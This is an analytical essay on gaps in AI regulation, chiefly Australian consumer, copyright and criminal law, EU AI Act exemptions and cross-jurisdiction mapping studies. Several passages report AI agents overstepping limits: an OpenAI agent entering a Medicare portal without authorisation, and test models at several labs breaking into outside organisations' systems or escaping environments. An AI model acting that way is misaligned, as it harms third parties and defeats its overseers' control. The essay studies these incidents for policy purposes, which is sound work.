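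The legal definition of "goods" includes computer software. In 2016, in the ACCC's case against the games company Valve, the Federal Court held that software supplied online counts even though the buyer receives nothing tangible. However, data that a computer does not execute may not count. That could exclude most of a downloadable AI model, which consists mainly of a very large file of numbers that a much smaller program reads. The Treasury thinks that AI is likely to count as software, but its example of an AI service is an online chatbot that answers consumers' questions. A companion chatbot that runs on a phone might therefore be a good, while the same chatbot in a web browser might be a service. If the chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm, the user's claim against the maker could depend on which version they had used.

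This resembles the doubt over whether a nanoscale form of an old chemical is "new". In both cases, the protections that apply depend on a word that lawmakers chose for older products, and whether a product fits that word may have little to do with how dangerous it is. But chemicals law may miss a real difference between a bulk powder and its nanoscale form, whereas consumer law may apply different rules to two chatbots that behave the same way.

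Some of the people the Treasury consulted wanted a third category for digital products, like the "digital content" in British law. The Treasury preferred to add digital products to the definition of goods. Many products combine a device, software and an online service, and a third category would give courts one more to choose from. Amending the definition would also keep the existing case law useful. The Treasury's preference seems right, provided the new wording covers software that people use without downloading. The government has said it will consult the states and territories on changes of this kind. The ACCC could improve its guidance, which contains few software examples, without waiting for any legislature.

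The law's coverage of psychological harm is also uncertain. The legislation excludes mental impairment short of a recognised psychiatric illness from its definition of personal injury. The Treasury suggests that courts might still compensate people for such impairment, but no court has yet applied the safety-defect rules to psychological harm, and no minister has ordered a recall on that ground. Until someone brings a case, a reviewer should record this as a possible gap.

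### Makers who keep control

Under the Consumer Law, a manufacturer includes anyone who "grows, extracts, produces, processes or assembles goods". This is easy to apply to a caravan but harder to apply to AI, because one company may train a model and sell it to a second, which trains it further on its own data and builds it into a product. The Treasury suggests explicitly mentioning makers of digital products, which would confirm that software has a manufacturer but might not settle which of the two companies it is.

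Consumers have some protection from this confusion. They can return a faulty product to the seller, who can recover the cost from a manufacturer at fault. If a foreign maker has no place of business in Australia, the importer counts as the manufacturer. Consumers need to show only that the product malfunctioned, not why. Suing for damages is harder, because the plaintiff must prove that the malfunction caused the harm, and the evidence may be inside a model that its owner treats as a trade secret.

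Two of the manufacturer's defences caused concern. One applies if the defect did not exist when the manufacturer supplied the product. The Treasury gives the example of a smart fridge that keeps receiving software updates from its manufacturer. If an update makes the fridge dangerous, the manufacturer could argue that the fridge was safe when supplied, even though the manufacturer introduced the fault. The Treasury suggests considering when the manufacturer gives up control, an idea already used elsewhere in the Consumer Law. The defence is a gap in the statute, since the ACCC cannot rewrite it.

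The other defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Some of those consulted feared that AI companies would use it whenever a model produced something unexpected. The Treasury saw no need for a change, because a company cannot establish the defence just by showing that it did not know about the defect. That reasoning covers faults that other researchers have already described. It is less clear what a court would do if everyone knew that a model sometimes gave dangerous advice but nobody could have predicted the particular answer that hurt someone.

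### A shorter case: copyright

Training a model usually involves copying large amounts of text or pictures. Australia's Copyright Act applies when someone copies a substantial part of a work in Australia without permission. The government has ruled out an exception for text and data mining, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, so developers who train models in Australia cannot rely on one.

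Many developers train their models abroad, and the Act does not cover copying there. Whether this is a gap depends on the baseline. Australian authors have never been able to use the Act against someone who copies a book in another country, so by the Monash baseline they have lost nothing. But the Act restricts importing infringing copies of a book, and may not restrict importing a model trained on it. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy under British law, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. An Australian court need not agree, but if it did, an imported model would be in a similar position to New Zealand's silver washing machine, which fell outside a law on hazardous substances because it produced the substance instead of containing it.

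Parliament could close the gap by attaching conditions to selling a model in Australia, which would be easier than policing copying overseas. Another option, which groups representing artists suggested to the Treasury, is to treat contract terms that give away training rights as unfair. The Treasury thought this would not suit a law meant for all kinds of contracts, and left the matter to the government's reference group on copyright and AI.

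### Kilograms and computing power

Some AI laws use numerical thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and puts extra duties on the model's provider. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

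6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

This model is just below the European threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just above, at 1.02 × 10²⁵, but its users would probably not notice a difference.

A weight limit, such as Australia's 10 kilograms a year for nanoscale research chemicals, is mainly a rough measure of exposure, since more material can reach more people. Computing power is a rough measure of what a model can do, and does not reflect how many people use it. Both measures can miss a hazard in similar ways. A kilogram of fine powder has more surface than a kilogram of coarse powder, and a developer with better methods can get more ability from the same computing power. If a new method halved the computing power needed, an equally capable version of the invented model would take 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. A developer can also let a finished model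 work longer on each problem, which can improve its answers without adding to the training total. And a small model trained on dangerous material may be riskier than a large one trained to translate.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the computation threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not one. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) advises regulators to use technical proxies sparingly and to focus on uses and effects. That is good advice for deciding what a company must do, but a regulator also has to decide which models to examine before anyone has used them. Computation is useful for that decision because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A threshold is therefore more defensible as a reason to test a model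 than as a finding that the model is dangerous.

Australia may avoid numerical thresholds. Its proposed rules for frontier companies would apply to developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). This trigger would stay current as training methods improve. But unless the bill defines the trigger further, a model could stop being covered when competitors overtook it, even though it had become no safer.

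### Who collects the gaps

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 assigned the last of the six steps to existing bodies. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, each regulator deals with AI in its own field and reports any gaps in the law to a new AI Safety Institute, which tests models, shares what it learns and advises ministers. King & Wood Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan* explains that the Plan did not rule out an AI Act, but meant that the mandatory guardrails the government had consulted on in 2024 would not go ahead.

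The arguments for this arrangement are much like those for the 2006 map. The medicines regulator knows more about medical software than a general AI agency would, and most Australian law already applies regardless of the technology. Existing regulators can also start work before Parliament agrees on anything new. A central body that receives reports from all of them might notice a problem that falls between two fields. Bowman and Hodge worried about this kind of gap with carbon nanotubes.

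Critics doubted it would work in practice. The Institute had A$30 million and no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. An opinion piece in Cyber Daily objected that the Institute could not stop or penalise an unsafe system. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, argue that liability is very hard to assign under existing law when a system acts partly on its own and nobody can explain its behaviour. They count at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory policies on AI within Australian governments alone, and almost no test cases in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. They also doubt that agencies will get the money or coordination they need.

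The criticism about test cases is the most damaging to the Treasury's conclusions, because several of them depend on what a court might decide. The lack of powers matters less for an institute that only collects gaps, as long as someone acts on its advice. But the Plan's section on safety includes no timetable for the regulators' reports and no commitment to publish them, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the system is working.

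Some laws did change in 2026. New South Wales extended work safety duties to AI in February, according to Failure First (2026), which adds that employers still have no clear account of what test evidence would satisfy those duties. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) notes that new federal privacy rules take effect on 10 December. They require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. This helps people find out that such decisions happen, but does not give them a right to have a human reconsider one.

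The larger change concerned the Plan itself. By July, Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026) was calling for more ambition than the Institute represented. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes a speech by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 15 July as signalling a significant shift, and lists copyright, consumer protection and cyber security among the areas for possible reform. On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safeguards, with duties for frontier developers and a new regulator to enforce them, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Mills expects legislation in early 2027.

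White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the announcement as a response to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal without authorisation. That suggests the break-in changed the policy more than any gap a regulator had reported. The incident also supports the critics' argument about powers, but it does not show that existing regulators are the wrong bodies for consumer law or medical software.

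A rapid review of the incident made 18 recommendations, including possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). An AI agent may not meet the trigger in the existing law. Australia's basic federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. An agent is not a legal person, and the company running it may have neither intended the access nor known about it. Only Parliament can close this gap, because it is in the statute.

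## What a map by area of law misses in AI

A reviewer who followed the six steps for Australian chatbots would not have come across the offence of unauthorised access, because criminal law is not one of the six areas. The list also omits financial regulation, competition law and electoral law. Bowman and Hodge drew it up in 2006 for materials that might poison people or pollute rivers, so they had little reason to include laws against fraud. The reviewer can find and add missing areas fairly easily by taking some harms that AI has already caused and asking which law each victim would use. Other omissions are harder to fix because they come from the sorting by area of law itself.

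### One model, many products

A general-purpose AI model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software. A bank uses it to check its own systems, a school uses it as a tutor, and a shop uses it to answer customers. Each sector's regulator examines only the product in its own sector, so nobody checks whether the tutor can break into computers unless one of the regulators thinks to. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that such capabilities are not visible from any single application.

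Carbon nanotubes also go into many products, but the 2006 map could place them under chemicals law before they became part of any product. That law covers a substance as an ingredient, whatever a manufacturer later makes from it. Its triggers had faults, but regulators at least had a scheme to repair. Most countries have no equivalent for AI models.

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including Australia, Britain, Japan and the European Union, that have no developer of the most advanced models. They looked for rules on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

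An empty cell in a map like this could mean that there is no rule or that nobody looked, and any regulatory map would be better for separating the two. To do so, the team searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance, using the same search terms everywhere, and sent the results to an outside expert. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only if a completed search found nothing, and marked the coverage as uncertain if they could not finish the search. Of their 105 records on incident reporting, 78 are confirmed absences.

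Only 22% of the provisions they found are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are in binding law, and 90 allow or require companies to assess themselves. Prohibitions mostly target a use of AI (90) rather than a capability (24) or a harmful outcome (13). A regulator can test for a capability before release, but can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it.

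Schwab and colleagues also found that four in five of the bodies involved have mandates older than general-purpose AI. An older mandate can still be useful, since a financial supervisor already has powers over banks. But the reporting duties under it may be limited to events such as data breaches, service outages or suspicious transactions, and so may not cover an AI incident that involves none of these, however serious.

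They find that no jurisdiction outside the European Union imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. This is not quite consistent with their listing Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as binding and as applying to the company that built the model. That article tells companies to make an effort to obtain certification, which may be why they don't count it as an exception. Either way, at most two legal systems in the sample have such a duty.

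The study excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, and it excludes defence everywhere. Its categories also come partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to do well.

A mapper can look for this kind of omission by starting from a capability instead of a product. For example, the mapper could take the ability to break into computers and check each area of law for a rule that requires someone to test a model for that ability before the model goes into a product. If no area has such a rule, the mapper has found a gap that no single regulator is likely to report.

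### Harm before anything is sold

Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that, between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that models under test had got into outside organisations' systems. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. The organisations affected had not bought anything, so a rule triggered by the sale of a product would not have helped them.

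The 2006 map covers laboratory accidents better when they involve materials than when they involve software. If a laboratory spills nanoparticles, work safety law protects its staff and environmental law protects people downstream, whether or not the laboratory ever sells anything. If software escapes from a test, there is no obvious counterpart to environmental law to protect people outside the laboratory.

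The EU's AI Act might fill that role, but it has a research exemption. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An agent that gets out of a simulation is in the real world, but nobody was testing it there for its intended purpose. Another exemption, in Article 2(6), applies to AI developed solely for scientific research, so it is unlikely to help a company that plans to sell its model.

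The Act's text also supports a good argument against the companies. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk, to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of them. The word "development" seems to add nothing if everything before release is exempt. The Act's preamble also says these models should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", although a preamble only guides interpretation. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope.

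Under the wording of Article 2(8), a company's position seems weakest if it was testing a model already on sale, because the article covers only what happens before a model goes on sale. Its position is strongest if the model is new and nobody outside the company has used it. A new version of an existing model falls between these cases, and the result could depend on whether a court treats the two versions as the same model.

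The European Commission has been able to investigate and fine model providers since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office thought them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Office's questions to leading developers include whether their models can break out of the environments they run in.

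In the latest news, from 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research, and no court has decided the question.

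Even if the Act applies, it may not require companies to report every such incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report its break-in but that companies may not have to report future ones. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of European and Californian law that found no duty in either to report near misses.

The exemption can also be too narrow. According to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), scientists who publish a model alongside a paper may be liable under the Act, despite its commitment not to regulate research. A law could therefore exempt a risky test inside a large company but apply to an academic who uploads a small model. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* finds that the boundary between laboratory and real world is also blurred in medicine, for example when a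 developer adds live data to a simulated environment.

The Monash team also worried about research exemptions, but for nanomaterials these involved small quantities in laboratories. An AI model can be at its most capable, and have the fewest safeguards, while its developer is still testing it.

A mapper can find gaps of this kind by drawing a timeline of training, internal testing, use inside the company, release and later updates, and marking the earliest stage at which each law can apply. If every mark falls at release or later, none of these laws covers the earlier stages, and decisions there are left to the developer. The same exercise works for compensation. The EU has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a renewed debate about who should be responsible for harm, including harm during testing.

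### Which documents the mapper reads

Two careful maps of the same country's regulation can differ because they draw on different documents. For the MIT-led study *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used 684 US federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recorded which of 14 sectors and 24 AI risks each document mentioned, and in how much detail. Beforehand, the team had compared several models with human reviewers on six documents. They checked the model's results against a survey in which 272 experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5.

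For each pair of a sector and a risk, the study calculates a divergence score:

divergence = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − sector's share of documents

The first term converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. The second is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector.

For example, the experts rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to AI-enabled fraud and scams, which is a 5, so the first term is (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. Of the 160 documents that mention this risk, 20%, or about 32, also mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

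Hung and colleagues score a whole sector by squaring its 24 divergences, averaging them and taking the square root. This gives extra weight to large mismatches. If there were only two risks, a sector with divergences of 0.4 and 0.4 would score 0.4, while one with 0 and 0.8 would score about 0.57, although both average 0.4. Finance has the highest score of any sector.

A second version of the score accounts for detail by replacing the sector's share with √(share × depth). Depth is the proportion of the relevant documents that describe actual governance measures, adjusted so that it never falls below 0.1. Across all risks, 38.7% of the documents that mention finance describe such measures. If the documents on finance and fraud were typical, the adjusted depth would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.387 = 0.45, and the coverage √(0.2 × 0.45) = 0.3. The divergence would then fall to 0.7, because the adjusted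 depth is higher than the share. Finance and health care still have the largest mismatches on this version.

Hung and colleagues recommend using the scores only to rank sectors, because the divergence for a sector with a rating of 5 reaches zero only if every document on the risk mentions that sector, which will hardly ever happen. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the law fails to deal with 80% of the problem. The documents also include proposals that never became law, and all documents count equally. A section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up research fellowships and mentions AI as a possible topic has the same weight as a major executive order.

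The larger problem is that the collection mostly excludes laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, the federal wire fraud statute can apply to someone who clones a voice to trick a customer into transferring money across state lines, because it covers the scheme whatever tool the fraudster uses. But it does not count towards finance's coverage. Finance and health care are among the most heavily regulated parts of the American economy, so their high scores may partly reflect how much of their law is older than AI. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this but add that general rules may not deal fully with problems such as opaque automated decisions.

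Bowman and Hodge worked in the opposite direction, starting with general law and asking how it applied to the new technology. A mapper who follows them and adds criminal law will find the fraud statute, but could easily miss risks that no existing law was written for. The MIT study is better placed to find such risks because it starts from a list of risks. For example, it shows that only nine of the 684 documents mention risks from AI agents interacting with one another, and only one of those gives any detail. A search organised by statute would be unlikely to reveal this gap in official attention.

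Schwab and colleagues' map of twenty jurisdictions is closer to the MIT study. It includes a law only if the law defines general-purpose AI or responds to risks particular to it, so an ordinary statute could still apply where they confirmed that no such law exists.

A mapper can check how much the choice of documents affects the map by filling in the same few cells twice, once from documents about AI and once from general law. If only general law covers a cell, the mapper should check whether AI would trigger that law. If a cell is covered only by AI documents, the mapper should find out whether any of them is binding. Cells that are empty both times should be examined first.

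### Adding a row for models

The simplest reply to the problem of capabilities is to add models to the map as a subject of their own, much as chemicals have theirs. The findings of Schwab and colleagues are enough to begin such a row for four jurisdictions, as the law stood on 30 July 2026:

| | European Union | South Korea | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers evaluate their models? | Yes, for systemic-risk models | Perhaps, under Article 30 | No | No |
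| Must developers report serious incidents? | Yes, for systemic-risk models | No | No, only a non-binding template | No, only guidance |
| Can the body that evaluates models act on its findings? | Yes | No | No | No |

The Australian column may change if Parliament passes the duties for frontier developers that the government announced in November. The row would also have the usual problems with triggers, including computing-power thresholds.

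Another reply is that duties on sellers and users matter more than duties on developers, at least in countries without a leading developer. Schwab and colleagues discuss the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks these countries have little hope of constraining leading developers and should focus on how people deploy AI. Some of their evidence supports his view, since about half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. Many harms also depend on how AI is used, such as when an employer relies on a biased hiring tool, and testing the underlying model might never reveal them.

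That is a good argument for keeping the six areas, but the extra row is still needed. A shop that rents a chatbot cannot remove a dangerous capability from the underlying model, and when an agent breaks out of a test, there may be no seller or user, only a developer. Countries without a leading developer still have some influence because they can make testing a condition of access to their markets.

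Neither reply deals with the speed of change. The New Zealand reviewers limited their conclusions to products on sale or close to it, and the same limit would cover a much shorter period for AI. Hung and colleagues note that fewer than 100 days separated GPT-5 from GPT-5.1, while the flood-forecasting act took 664 days from proposal to enactment. The act was probably not urgent, but at that pace six more updates could have appeared before it passed. Schwab and colleagues expect their findings to be out of date within months. It would make sense to repeat the mapping when a model passes a significant capability test, instead of on a fixed date. Duties to test for dangerous capabilities and report incidents should also last longer than rules about a particular kind of model.

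The replies also leave out what regulators can do. Schwab and colleagues found that five of the nine dedicated AI regulators in their sample have no enforcement powers. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on its findings. Schwab and colleagues recorded legal powers but not whether a body has the staff, money or skill to use them. The depth measure in the MIT study has a similar limit, since a detailed document may have no effect.

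For each regulator, a mapper could add how many technical staff it has, whether it can demand access to a model, and how many models it tested last year. Most of this is not in any statute, so the mapper would have to read annual reports or ask the regulators. Without it, readers could easily overrate the "yes" entries in the European column. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission is still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It could be taking care or be short of staff, and a reader cannot tell which from the text of the Act.
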